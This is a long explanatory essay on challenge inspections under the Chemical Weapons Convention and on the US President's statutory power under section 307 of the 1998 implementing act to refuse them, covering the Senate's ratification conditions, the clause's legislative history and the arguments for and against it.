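# The US president's power to refuse chemical weapons inspections, and whether partners in an AI treaty would accept one like it

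## How challenge inspections work under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Governments negotiated it in Geneva for more than two decades and opened it for signature in January 1993. It entered into force in April 1997. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlaws the use of poison gas in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 outlaws germ weapons, but neither provides for regular inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention does, and its inspectors may go to private companies as well as military bases.

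Under Article I, each state party (a country bound by the treaty) promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. It must also destroy the weapons and weapons plants it already has. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, a commentary the US government wrote before the treaty took effect, the ban covers even the use of chemical weapons to retaliate against a chemical attack. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or protection against gas, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that use. The same compound can therefore be legal at one plant and banned at another, and it usually takes a visit to tell which.

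The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the convention's inspections. All the states parties sit in its Conference, 41 of them sit on its Executive Council, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General employs the inspectors. Most of their work is routine inspections, which are scheduled visits to facilities that a state has declared: weapons depots, destruction plants, former weapons factories, and commercial plants that handle listed chemicals. The state has 39 to 123 hours between notice and access, depending on the kind of site. Smithson, in *Still Rudderless*, counted more than 500 inspections in 29 countries by mid-June 1999, 120 of them at commercial plants.

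Challenge inspections are meant to catch a country that leaves a secret plant off its list of declared sites. Any state party that suspects another of a violation can have the OPCW send inspectors at short notice to any site, declared or not. Tucker (2001), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, called challenge inspections a safety net against clandestine production, though no state had asked for one in the treaty's first four years.

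### The American proposal of 1984

The idea of challenge inspections came from the United States. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the talks that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, prepared in about 1989, describes the decade of deadlock that preceded it. Through the 1970s, Western governments pressed for compulsory on-site inspection, while the Soviet Union and its allies held that a state was free to accept or refuse a request.

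In April 1984 President Reagan settled the American position in a secret White House directive, *U.S. Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons* (1984). He approved "anywhere-anytime" challenge inspections of military sites and of facilities that a government owned or controlled. In the same directive he told officials to look for security measures to protect sensitive facilities unrelated to chemical weapons. On 18 April Vice-President George Bush presented the draft treaty, known as CD/500, to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He told the delegates that such openness "would come at a price" that Washington was willing to accept, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984). According to Smithson, the proposal shocked other governments. Arms control had until then relied on satellites and spies, and the two superpowers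 had not exchanged even routine inspections.

CD/500, the American draft, was narrower than Smithson's summary of it as any time, any place and no right of refusal. Its Article X required states to accept inspections on 48 hours' notice, but only at government facilities, and only a five-country panel that included the United States and the Soviet Union could initiate them. Article XI let states refuse inspections at all other sites. The American drafters had in mind the Fourth Amendment, which protects private premises from unreasonable searches. In April 1986 the United States extended the no-refusal rule to any facility, including private ones, that supplied goods or services to the government, so that countries with little private industry would not carry more of the burden. Soviet diplomats still wanted the rule to cover every private firm.

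Moscow was hostile at first, and its chief negotiator, Viktor Issraelyan, called the draft a setback in July 1984, NZPA-Reuter reported. UNIDIR dates the change in the Soviet bloc's attitude to the second half of the 1980s, particularly 1987. The American position then shifted too. In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan submitted a new joint proposal on challenge inspections, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a later brief against the treaty, criticizes Washington for dropping its demand for "any time, anywhere" inspections. The Americans still kept the rule against refusal, and the final treaty applies it to private sites that CD/500 would have let a state close to inspectors. In exchange, states got a good deal of control over what inspectors see once they arrive.

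### From request to report

Article IX of the Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets out the rights and duties for challenge inspections, and Part X of the Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the timetable.

The treaty encourages a state party that suspects a breach to ask the other country for an explanation first, but does not require this before an inspection request. The state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request must specify the country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the requesting state does not have to hand over sensitive intelligence. It can also withhold the site's location until the Director-General needs it to notify the other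 country, which leaves less time for a warning to leak.

The Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three quarters of all its members vote to reject it as frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. That takes 31 of the 41 members, so an abstention works in favor of the inspection. Neither the requesting nor the suspected state may take part. The rule was a compromise. Some developing countries feared abuse and wanted the Council to decide whether each inspection should happen, while the United States and others wanted inspections to start automatically and got most of what they wanted.

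Paragraph 10 of Article IX obliges the suspected state (the host) to permit the inspection. In its *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the US government called this duty unconditional, with "no right of refusal". It contrasted this with the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty, a 1990 agreement on tanks, artillery and other non-nuclear arms, which let a state refuse a challenge inspection.

The Director-General must send the host the request, including the location, at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due at the point of entry. The team includes no nationals of the host or the requesting state, though the requesting state may send an observer if the host agrees. Most of the later deadlines in Part X are counted from the team's arrival at the point of entry.

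The host and inspectors first settle the site's boundary. The requesting state draws a perimeter, which must run at least 10 meters outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The host has 24 hours from the team's arrival to accept that perimeter or propose another that contains the whole requested area. The host must bring the team to the perimeter within 36 hours of its arrival. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the perimeter, the host's proposed boundary stands.

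Those two periods add up to 108 hours, and the host must let the inspectors inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival. With the minimum notice, a host can therefore have five full days between learning which site is under suspicion and letting inspectors in. Access to declared facilities is faster. At most of them, the host must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours and may spend no more than three hours on briefing before it gives access.

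Five days is long enough to move evidence, a risk the treaty only partly addresses. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The inspectors take over monitoring the exits as soon as they reach the perimeter. They may photograph and film the traffic and, within limits, inspect departing vehicles, but they may not inspect people or their private cars. They may also take samples of air, soil and effluent in a band up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter. These measures would miss a truck that left in the first hours after the notice, before recording began.

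Once inside, the team has 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. It must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base, and the host must receive a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection's end. The host may ask the Secretariat to withhold confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report is due within 30 days and goes to every state party. It must include the facts and the team's assessment of how much access and cooperation the host gave.

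The Executive Council then considers whether anyone broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. A state that abused this right may have to pay part of the cost. The Council can recommend measures to the Conference. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* says the Council cannot rule that a violation has occurred, because the United States and others insisted on leaving that judgment to each government. If a host obstructs the inspectors, other governments draw their own conclusions from the written record of the obstruction.

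### What the host may hide and what it may not

Inside the perimeter, the inspectors and the host negotiate how far the team may go and what it may do there, sampling included. These are the rules of managed access. Under paragraph 48 of Part X the host may, among other things:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- shroud displays, stores and equipment, including computers;
- log off computer systems and switch off data displays;
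- restrict the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present;
- have inspectors pick a set number or percentage of buildings at random instead of seeing all of them;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

The list is open-ended, and the *Article-by-Article Analysis* interprets it as allowing a host to deny access to particular buildings within the perimeter. The host does not have to give its reasons, and it can interpret "sensitive installation" broadly because the treaty does not define the term.

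A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means, and to show that whatever it has covered or closed does not serve the suspected purpose. It might lift part of a shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use these restrictions to conceal a breach of the ban. Because the duty is only to make a reasonable effort, a host can meet it and still leave the inspectors unsure.

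Paragraph 41 of Part X makes separate allowances for constitutional limits and for national security. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access" after taking into account its constitutional obligations on property rights and on searches and seizures. This clause limits the duty to give access itself. The American negotiators needed it because of the Fourth Amendment. The US government interprets it to mean that the United States may use its own constitutional procedures to get the inspectors in, and does not break the treaty if those procedures restrict what the inspectors can enter.

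The national security clause gives the host the right "under managed access" to take the measures necessary to protect national security. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* ties that phrase to paragraphs 47 and 48, which cover the negotiation of access and the shrouding of equipment, so the measures are ones a host takes during an inspection. The host must still provide access within the requested perimeter and meet the 108-hour deadline. The clause therefore allows a government to cover every screen in a laboratory, but not to turn the inspection team back at the airport.

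In practice, restricting access during an inspection can come close to refusing the inspection outright. A determined host might close one building after another, citing national security each time and offering little in return. Even so, the inspectors would be at the site's perimeter with soil samples from around it and a log of the traffic, and they would report how little the host had let them see. After an outright refusal, they would have no samples or log and could report only that the host had refused.

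### Reservations and withdrawal

A state that disliked these rules could do little to change them when it joined. Governments often attach a reservation to a treaty, a formal statement that excludes or alters the effect of a provision for them alone. Under Article XXII, the Convention's Articles "shall not be subject to reservations" and its Annexes "shall not be subject to reservations incompatible with its object and purpose". The duty to permit a challenge inspection is in Article IX, so no state can make a reservation to it. The timetable and the rules of managed access are in an Annex, so a state can make a reservation to them if it is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The text is a compromise between most countries, which wanted to bar reservations to the basic obligations, and the United States, which wanted to remain free to make reservations.

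A state can still withdraw from the convention under Article XVI if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give 90 days' notice, stating what those events are, to the other parties, the Executive Council, the UN Security Council and the UN Secretary-General, who acts as depositary. The timetable for a challenge inspection is far shorter than 90 days, so a government could not escape one already under way by announcing its withdrawal.

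In 1998 Congress gave the President the power to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. This presidential veto is in section 307 of the law that implements the Convention in the United States, but the treaty itself does not provide for it.

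## The presidential veto and the Senate's conditions of ratification

Section 307 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act is a single sentence of 44 words. It appears in the U.S. Code as section 6727 of Title 22, under the heading "National security exception". Congress passed the act in October 1998 as the domestic law by which the United States carries out the treaty.

Eighteen months earlier, the Senate had consented to the treaty subject to 28 conditions, which bind the President in US law. The veto is not one of them, although several restrict inspections.

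### The wording of section 307

Section 307 limits the purpose of a refusal only through its opening words, "Consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons". A President who turned inspectors away to hide an American nerve gas plant would be acting outside the power. For other sites the limit is weak, because keeping inspectors out of a satellite factory does not slow the elimination of chemical weapons. Congress used tighter language elsewhere in the Act. Section 304 requires prompt and reasonable inspections "consistent with the provisions of the Convention", and it protects a company's financial and research data "unless required by the Convention". Section 307 refers to the treaty's objective, not its provisions, so its wording does not make the power depend on whether the treaty permits the refusal.

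Section 307 lets the President deny "a request to inspect", and the better reading is that this covers both routine and challenge inspections. The Act defines "challenge inspection" and "routine inspection", but section 307 uses neither term. Section 302, which deals with agreements covering declared plants, also preserves the owner's right to withhold consent to "an inspection request". The argument for a narrower reading is that only a challenge inspection starts with a request, since the OPCW notifies a state of a routine one. The political argument has been about challenge inspections, which can reach secret defense sites that no government would put on a list of chemical plants.

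The verb "deny" better describes refusing an inspection before it begins than stopping one under way. Once the team was inside, a President would have to rely on managed access, or argue that the power to refuse a whole inspection includes the power to cut it short.

The President can refuse an inspection of "any facility in the United States," public or private, even if it does no defense work and holds no classified material. The U.S. Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998) defines the United States to include its territories and possessions and all places under its jurisdiction or control, such as American ships and aircraft. A military base abroad arguably counts too. The President can refuse an inspection even if the facility's owner would have welcomed it.

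The power applies "in cases where the President determines" that there is a threat. The phrase "in cases" suggests a separate decision for each request, so a standing order against all inspections would fit the text badly. The Act sets no standard of proof for this determination, although Congress did set one elsewhere. Section 103, for example, requires a determination that "persuasive information is available" before the President imposes sanctions on a foreign government for helping to leak American business secrets.

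The President can refuse an inspection after determining that it "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States", so a possible threat is enough. By comparison, one of the grounds for the President to object to an individual inspector under section 303 is a reasonable belief that the person's participation "would pose a risk". The treaty's withdrawal clause sets a much higher threshold.

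Section 303 allows objections to an inspector over risks to "national security or economic well-being", whereas section 307 mentions only national security interests. A President who refused an inspection only to protect a commercial formula would be stretching the text. The Congressional Research Service (2002), which prepares briefings for Congress, described the veto and the ban on sending samples abroad together as protecting both national security and proprietary business information. The sample ban can protect business information without stretching the text.

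### The checks that Congress left out

Section 307 sets no deadline and does not require the President to give reasons, tell Congress or the OPCW, or offer inspectors another way to settle the suspicion. Congress attached at least some of these checks to other decisions under the same Act, as the table shows.

| Decision | Who decides | Test | Explanation or report | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
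| Refuse an inspection (section 307) | President | The inspection may threaten national security interests | None required | Not mentioned |
| Object to an individual inspector (section 303) | President | Great weight to a reasonable belief about terrorism, serious crime, or a risk to security or the economy | Annual report gives the number barred | No review |
| Carry out a challenge inspection without the owner's consent (section 305) | Federal judge | Probable cause | Government must give the judge its evidence | The judge's approval is required |
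| Waive sanctions on a foreign government (section 103) | President | Necessary to protect national security interests | Written certification to Congress, with reasons | Not mentioned |

The sanctions waiver is the closest comparison, because the President also makes it case by case as a national security judgment. Under section 103, as the U.S. Code sets it out, the President must certify the waiver in writing, with supporting reasons, to the Speaker of the House and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The waiver takes effect only when Congress receives the certification. Congress could have copied this procedure into section 307 almost word for word.

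The annual report to Congress leaves a similar gap. Section 309 requires the President to report each year, in classified and unclassified form, on "inspections made under the Convention". The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* (1997), as printed in the Congressional Record, lists what the report must contain, including the number of inspections on US territory, their cost, any suspected industrial espionage, the number of inspectors the United States barred, and cases in which inspections outside the United States were disrupted or delayed. The list does not include refusals at home, and a refused inspection is not an inspection "made". A President could therefore comply with section 309 without ever mentioning a veto. The committees would probably hear of one anyway, from the requesting state or the OPCW, but would have no statutory right to an explanation.

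Section 303 expressly bars courts from reviewing the President's objection to an inspector. Section 307 has no such bar, so a lawyer could argue that Congress left courts free to review the President's refusal of an inspection. That argument would probably fail, because the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that courts cannot review a decision that a statute commits to the President's discretion, and the words "may deny" and "determines" in section 307 give the President that discretion. A plaintiff would also be hard to find, since the site's owner would usually welcome the refusal and a foreign government would take its complaint to The Hague.

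A presidential refusal also changes the owner's legal position. Section 306 makes it unlawful to willfully block an inspection "authorized by this chapter", with civil penalties of up to $25,000 a day and up to a year in prison. Under section 303, no inspection may take place unless the United States National Authority, the government's official contact with the OPCW, has authorized it. If the President denies the request, the inspection is not authorized, and a company that refuses entry commits no offense.

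### The Senate's 28 conditions

On April 24, 1997, the U.S. Senate (1997) consented to ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention, subject to conditions on matters including tear gas, Russian finances and the American share of the OPCW's budget. None of the conditions lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

In some of the conditions, the Senate assumed that challenge inspections would take place. Condition 13 requires the President to seek a challenge inspection urgently when there is persuasive information that another party is violating the treaty in a way that threatens US national security. Condition 22 caps the American contribution at $25 million a year, but allows the President and Congress to exceed the cap if the OPCW would otherwise be unable to conduct challenge inspections. The Senate declared in condition 10 that the treaty served American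 interests only if every party complied strictly, "measured by performance and not by efforts, intentions, or commitments to comply".

The president's veto under section 307 is a purely domestic power, so it cannot change US obligations to the other parties. It is not a reservation, because a state has to make reservations when it joins a treaty. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and section 307 became law in October 1998.

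The Senate did discuss reservations, in conditions 1 and 17. Condition 1 required the President to certify that the United States had told all the other parties that the Senate "reserves the right" to attach reservations, despite the treaty's ban on them in Article XXII. Condition 17 gives the constitutional argument. Treaties need the consent of two thirds of the senators present, and the Senate regarded its amendments and reservations as a late stage of the negotiation, a view it traced to Senator Henry Cabot Lodge at the turn of the twentieth century. It concluded, in a "sense of the Senate" (a statement of opinion), that American negotiators should stop agreeing to clauses that prevent reservations and that the Senate should not accept such clauses in future treaties. The senators defended their right to attach reservations in both conditions, but did not use it in either to exclude the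 duty to admit challenge inspections.

Condition 12 provides that nothing in the treaty requires or authorizes any action by the United States that the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". This gives little support to a national security veto, because the Constitution does not forbid the government to let inspectors into its own secret facilities. The condition matters most for private property, where the Fourth Amendment limits searches.

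#### Samples

Condition 18 required the President to certify, before ratification, that no sample collected in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad for analysis. Congress later prohibited sending samples abroad for analysis outright in section 304 of the Act.

The ban on sending samples abroad limits what an inspection can prove. The treaty's Verification Annex provides for designated laboratories outside the inspected country, where chemists can check a result with equipment that inspectors cannot carry. In the United States, inspectors must analyze their samples on site or in an American laboratory, so a government that suspects the United States of a violation has to trust a laboratory on American territory. Inspectors can still enter and take samples, so the ban restricts them less than the veto does.

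#### Warrants

Under Condition 28, the government must obtain a search warrant if an owner refuses to admit inspectors. Routine inspections require an administrative warrant, which courts grant for regulatory checks without evidence of a crime. Challenge inspections require a criminal warrant, which must be based on probable cause and describe the place and the things to be searched or seized.

Under Section 305 of the Act, an owner may withhold consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason". If the owner does, a judge must promptly issue a warrant for a routine inspection once the government has sworn to a list of facts, chiefly that the site is subject to inspection and that the OPCW selected it properly. For a challenge inspection, the government must give the judge the requesting state's evidence or reasons and any other evidence showing probable cause to believe that someone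 has violated the Act.

A warrant could be hard to get, because the requesting state may have little evidence beyond the intelligence it can withhold. If a judge found the evidence too weak, the inspectors could not enter a private site against the owner's will, and the President would not need to refuse the inspection. The United States would then rely on the treaty's allowance for constitutional limits on searches. Section 305 also allows the government to seek a warrant but does not require it to, so an administration that disliked a request could let the owner's refusal stand.

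The warrant rule protects owners from the government and the inspectors, and an owner can waive it by consenting to the inspection. It does nothing for a government laboratory, because the government is the owner. The veto protects the state's own secrets, wherever they are held.

#### Clinton's certifications

The day after the Senate vote, President Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, promised to implement all 28 conditions, without prejudice to his constitutional authority. He also sent Congress the certifications that the resolution required. In the text reprinted by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, he certified under condition 1 that the United States had informed all the other parties of the Senate's claim about reservations. The United States deposited its instrument of ratification the same day, four days before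 the treaty entered into force. Other governments therefore knew of the Senate's general claim from the start, but the veto did not yet exist.

### The defeated condition on inspectors

The resolution originally had 33 conditions. The Senate agreed to the first 28 as a block on April 23, according to the Congressional Record (1997), and left the other five open to motions to strike. One of the five, condition 31, would have required the United States to reject every inspector from a country that supported terrorism or had violated American nonproliferation law.

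Senator Rod Grams of Minnesota argued that inspectors from states such as Iran would try to obtain classified or confidential business information. The treaty already allowed the United States to refuse specific inspectors, and he wanted a fixed policy of refusing those from such states.

The Congressional Record (1997) also contains the case for striking condition 31, which barred inspectors from certain countries. Opponents of the condition argued that the United States could already bar individual inspectors, without giving a reason, when the OPCW proposed its list each year. A blanket ban by nationality, they said, would invite other countries to bar all Americans, when one aim of joining was to have American inspectors take the lead in finding violations. It would also miss a known spy from a country that was not on the list. The opponents preferred to require the President to give the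 intelligence committees the nationality of each approved inspector and any damaging information about that person. They could not offer this as a substitute because the Senate's procedural agreement allowed only motions to strike, so they urged colleagues to strike the condition and put "more sensible language" in the implementing bill.

On April 24 the Senate struck condition 31 by 56 votes to 44, according to the U.S. Senate's list of roll-call votes. This was the closest of the five votes to strike a condition. The other four passed by at least 66 to 34, and the Senate then approved ratification by 74 to 26.

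Section 303 of the implementing bill requires the President to give "great weight" to a reasonable belief that an inspector has links to terrorism, has committed what would be a felony in the United States, or poses a risk to security or the economy. This is much more flexible than condition 31. But section 307 of the same bill allows the President to refuse the entire inspection team. The Senate had this bill before it by late May, although in April a majority had rejected a ban on some inspectors, partly because other countries might retaliate.

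### How the veto became law

Senator Richard Lugar introduced the implementing bill, S. 610, on April 17, 1997, for himself and Senator Joseph Biden. The bill is marked "by request", which in Congress usually means that the executive branch asked for its introduction. This first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* (1997), had no national security exception, and its drafters tried to make sure that inspections would go ahead. Section 406 prohibited courts from issuing any order that would limit the OPCW's ability to conduct inspections required or authorized by the treaty. It also set one simple warrant procedure for both routine and challenge inspections, with no need to show probable cause of a crime. According to Section 408, the bill's purpose was to enable the United States "to comply with its obligations" under the treaty.

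The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the bill's whole text. Its version includes the veto, the ban on sending samples abroad and the criminal warrant for challenge inspections, and drops the limit on court orders and the statement of purpose. The Congressional Research Service likewise traces the veto to the committee's revision of the bill. The two texts do not show which senator proposed it.

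The sample ban and the warrant rule carry out conditions 18 and 28, which the full Senate had adopted in April. The veto carries out none of the Senate's conditions, so the committee was adding a restriction on inspections that the Senate had not asked for.

The bill reached the Senate floor on May 23, 1997, less than a month after ratification. Senator Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, called it "the product of negotiation with the administration" and with Democrats. His explanation of how it protected Americans covered compensation for lost property, the warrant requirement and the confidentiality of business information, but not section 307. Biden supported the bill as a compromise but objected to the veto. The Senate adopted the committee's text without objection and passed the bill that day. The list of roll-call votes shows none on S. 610, so the Senate approved the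 veto without a recorded vote.

The administration's attitude to the clause is harder to establish. Its preferred bill had no veto, which suggests that it neither wanted nor needed one. Hatch's remark suggests that it accepted the committee's text to get a bill passed, but he was speaking of the bill as a whole. The administration also had good reason to accept that text, because until Congress acted, the government had no settled legal authority to collect the data the treaty required from chemical companies or to bring inspectors into private plants.

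The House instead attached implementing legislation to a bill imposing sanctions on foreign companies and individuals that helped Iran's missile program. Clinton vetoed that bill in June 1998 because of the sanctions. His veto left the United States without an implementing law more than a year after it joined the treaty. This was an ordinary veto of legislation, unrelated to the power in section 307.

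Congress included S. 610, without amendment, in the huge spending bill it passed in October 1998, and the Implementation Act became law on October 21 as Division I of that bill. According to the Congressional Research Service, the treaty's supporters had backed S. 610 in 1997 but intended to revise the veto and the sample ban before final enactment. They expected to do this in conference, where the House and Senate negotiate the differences between their versions of a bill. No conference on S. 610 took place, so Section 307 became law with the wording the Judiciary Committee had approved in 1997.

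This history weakens any claim that the veto was part of the Senate's bargain for accepting the treaty. The 74 senators who voted for ratification did so without it, and the bill that contained it came later. Some of them may have expected the implementing law to include such protection, but they did not make their consent depend on it.

### Executive Order 13128

The Act instructed the President to issue an executive order assigning the work of carrying it out. Clinton did so in Executive Order 13128 of June 25, 1999. He made the State Department the National Authority and had it coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce and Energy. He authorized the Secretary of Commerce to obtain warrants to inspect the facilities that Commerce regulates, to suspend export privileges and to handle penalty proceedings. He also had the National Authority decide, in coordination with the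 other departments, whether disclosing confidential business information is in the national interest.

The order does not mention section 307. Its section 5, a general clause, allows the departments to carry out functions "not otherwise assigned in the Act" that are necessary to implement the treaty. This can hardly include the veto, because the Act assigns that power specifically to the President, and refusing an inspection that the treaty requires is hard to describe as implementing it. The order therefore leaves the decision with the President.

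The order also sets no procedure for making that decision. It does not name an official to recommend a refusal, require anyone to check first whether managed access would be enough, or provide for telling the OPCW. These gaps would matter in a real case, because the host can have as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. Under the Act, the government must notify the owner of a site within six hours of learning of a routine inspection, or as soon as possible after that. For a challenge inspection it can choose "any appropriate time", so a President could refuse the request before the company concerned knew about it.

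## The case for the veto and the case against it

Congress never properly debated whether a President should have this power. Senators argued about inspections before ratification, but section 307, the veto clause, did not exist yet. Five senators spoke about the bill on May 23, and only Joseph Biden mentioned the veto, which he opposed (Congressional Record, 1997). Most of the arguments for the veto therefore come from people who were attacking inspections in general, or the whole treaty, and apply to it only indirectly.

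### What the treaty's critics feared

Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona detailed the fears about inspections in a statement in the Congressional Record (1997) of May 1, a week after the ratification vote. He warned that a challenge inspection could take place at "literally any building on U.S. territory", even if its owner had nothing to report under the treaty. Inspectors would bring mass spectrometers, which identify chemicals from small traces, and could use them to work out how a company made its products. They might also secretly take samples or collect data, and their hosts would struggle to catch them.

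Kyl took his examples from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. A label on a drum can reveal the purity of a raw material and the name of its supplier. A control panel shows the temperature and pressure of a process, and an engineer can estimate flow rates from the layout of the pipes. In a survey the office cited, eight of 11 companies reported attempts to steal their business information, and six of the 21 incidents cost them $86.25 million. These incidents were ordinary industrial espionage, not theft by arms inspectors.

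Most of this evidence concerns trade secrets, while section 307 protects only national security interests. The evidence is most relevant to defense contractors, whose trade secrets are often military secrets too. Kyl cited a Defense Department estimate that hosting inspectors at a plant doing highly proprietary work, such as making advanced composites, could cost $200,000 to $500,000. He also pointed out that the Aerospace Industries Association opposed the treaty, although the Chemical Manufacturers Association supported it. An aircraft factory uses plenty of solvents and resins, so a rival government could invent a plausible reason to request an inspection.

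Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, focused on who the inspectors would be and what legal authority they would have. His resolution of ratification contained no veto, but it included the ban on inspectors from hostile states that the Senate struck out. Helms and Trent Lott, the majority leader, also got the administration to accept the search warrant rule, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

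The worry about hostile inspectors still gives the veto some support. The United States can strike individual inspectors off the OPCW's list in advance, but the Verification Annex does not let a host remove a team member after receiving notice of the inspection. If American intelligence identified a spy on the team after that notice, the government could restrict what the spy saw, but only a veto would keep the spy out of the site.

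The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, published its paper the day before the ratification vote. The foundation warned that inspectors would demand that American businesses give them "an exhaustive look at their plants, their products, and their files and databases." It also complained that companies working for the government might have no right to insist on a warrant. Section 102 of the Judiciary Committee's bill dealt with that complaint by preventing the government from making anyone give up constitutional rights under the treaty as a condition of a contract. Biden objected to this limit as well as to the veto.

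The Heritage Foundation's 1994 brief proposed a different way to keep inspectors out. It called for Washington to negotiate a new treaty modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes five countries as nuclear powers and does not oblige them to accept inspections. The United States would have kept some chemical weapons and avoided intrusive inspections. Other governments would probably have rejected such a deal, but the exemption would have required their agreement in the treaty itself, whereas Congress claimed one in section 307 without asking them.

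Kyl thought the United States would get little in return for the risks of inspection. He quoted a 1993 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, which concluded that challenge inspections "can be thwarted by a nation determined to preserve a small, secret program". Such a nation would use the delays and the managed access rules. The treaty can give a host five days, and Kyl cited testimony by William Webster, a former director of the CIA, that a factory could remove all traces of chemical weapons production in less than nine hours.

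This evidence gives the veto only limited support, because someone who thinks that hosts can easily defeat inspections has less reason to want a power to refuse them. If managed access lets a cheating government hide a nerve gas program, it should usually let an honest one hide a radar. The inspectors' instruments detect chemicals and not radars, which makes the radar easier to hide.

### From those fears to a defense of the clause

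The best case for section 307 starts from a rare but serious emergency. Suppose a rival government asks to inspect a hangar where the Air Force keeps a secret aircraft. Officials can shroud the aircraft, but they must still make every reasonable effort to show that the shroud does not hide chemical weapons, and they have only days to work out how. If they misjudge what the inspectors can learn, they cannot get the secret back. If the president refuses the inspection, the United States can try to settle any lingering suspicion about the hangar later, by other means.

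The United States also had less to hide from chemical inspectors than most of the countries it worried about. Congress had already ordered the American stockpile destroyed, with or without a treaty. An inspection of the hangar would therefore risk a real secret to confirm that the United States was not doing something it had already given up. But other governments cannot take the American account on trust, and the United States would not accept the same argument from Russia or Iran.

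A second defense rests on the President's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Supreme Court wrote in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the authority to control access to national security information comes mainly from that role and does not need a grant from Congress. On this view, the President has a duty to protect military secrets, a promise to foreign governments cannot remove that duty, and section 307 only confirms it.

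Putting the power in a statute would still make a practical difference. Without section 307, officials who turned away inspectors would be defying both the treaty and the rest of the Act. The Heritage Foundation argued in 1997 that American officials tend to obey arms treaties more strictly than the text requires. Its main example was the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, which it said Washington was applying to short-range defenses that the treaty did not cover. Anyone who shares that view has a reason to want the power to refuse written into law. But if the President could refuse anyway, Congress only gave officials some legal reassurance, while drawing every other party's attention to the power.

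Defenders can also compare a refusal with withdrawal from the treaty. A President who had to choose between exposing a vital secret and leaving the treaty might leave. Refusing a single inspection would let the United States stay in and keep its vote in the OPCW, its inspectors and its right to request inspections of other countries. A refusal would also stop the inspection, whereas withdrawal would take effect too late. But the treaty expressly permits withdrawal and has no provision for refusal. Withdrawal also has such serious consequences that a President would consider it only in an extreme case. Refusal has milder consequences, so it is easier to misuse, especially when the legal test is so easy to meet. The comparison also leaves out managed access, which is milder than either.

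The Clinton administration's defenses of the clause were much weaker. According to Smithson, some officials called it boilerplate that would protect the country against frivolous requests. Others said it was harmless because no President would ever use it. Senator Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, attributed the second defense to the White House in the debate of May 22, 1998 (Congressional Record, 1998). Officials did not claim in either defense that a real secret needed this protection.

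Domenici and Smithson both replied that the treaty already deals with frivolous requests, because the Executive Council can block them and penalize the state that makes them. This is only a partial answer, because blocking a request takes a large majority of the Council. A request made in bad faith could easily get through, and a penalty afterward would not restore a lost secret. The officials who called the clause harmless had the weaker argument, because a power that no President will use cannot protect any secrets, and even slight harm abroad would then outweigh its benefits.

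### The objections of Biden, Domenici, Smithson and Tucker

Biden's first objection was that the United States had ratified the treaty less than a month before, and had thereby agreed to allow inspections, subject to its constitutional requirements. "With few exceptions, denial of a duly authorized inspection would violate the convention," he told the Senate on May 23, 1997 (Congressional Record). Smithson agreed in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, early 1998), writing that the clause directly contradicted the duty to accept challenge inspections. Leklem (1998), in *CWC Implementing Legislation Passed by Senate; Future Uncertain*, also concluded that the clause violated the letter and intent of the treaty, and reported that OPCW officials were especially concerned about it and the ban on sending samples abroad.

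Kyl also thought that the United States should not promise what it would not do. He wrote in the Congressional Record that American law would prevent the inspections the country had agreed to, because owners could insist on warrants, and he concluded that it should not have agreed to them. Biden thought that the country should make the promise and keep it. The veto fits neither position well, because the United States remains in the treaty but reserves the power to ignore one of its main duties.

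#### The danger of a precedent

Biden's second objection was that the veto would do harm even if no President used it. He argued that "the mere inclusion of this provision" would encourage other countries to refuse inspections on national security grounds, and he was sure that China would seize on it. According to the Congressional Record, he repeated the warning almost word for word a year later, when the Senate considered the same clause as part of the Iran missile bill, and this time he named Iran as well as China.

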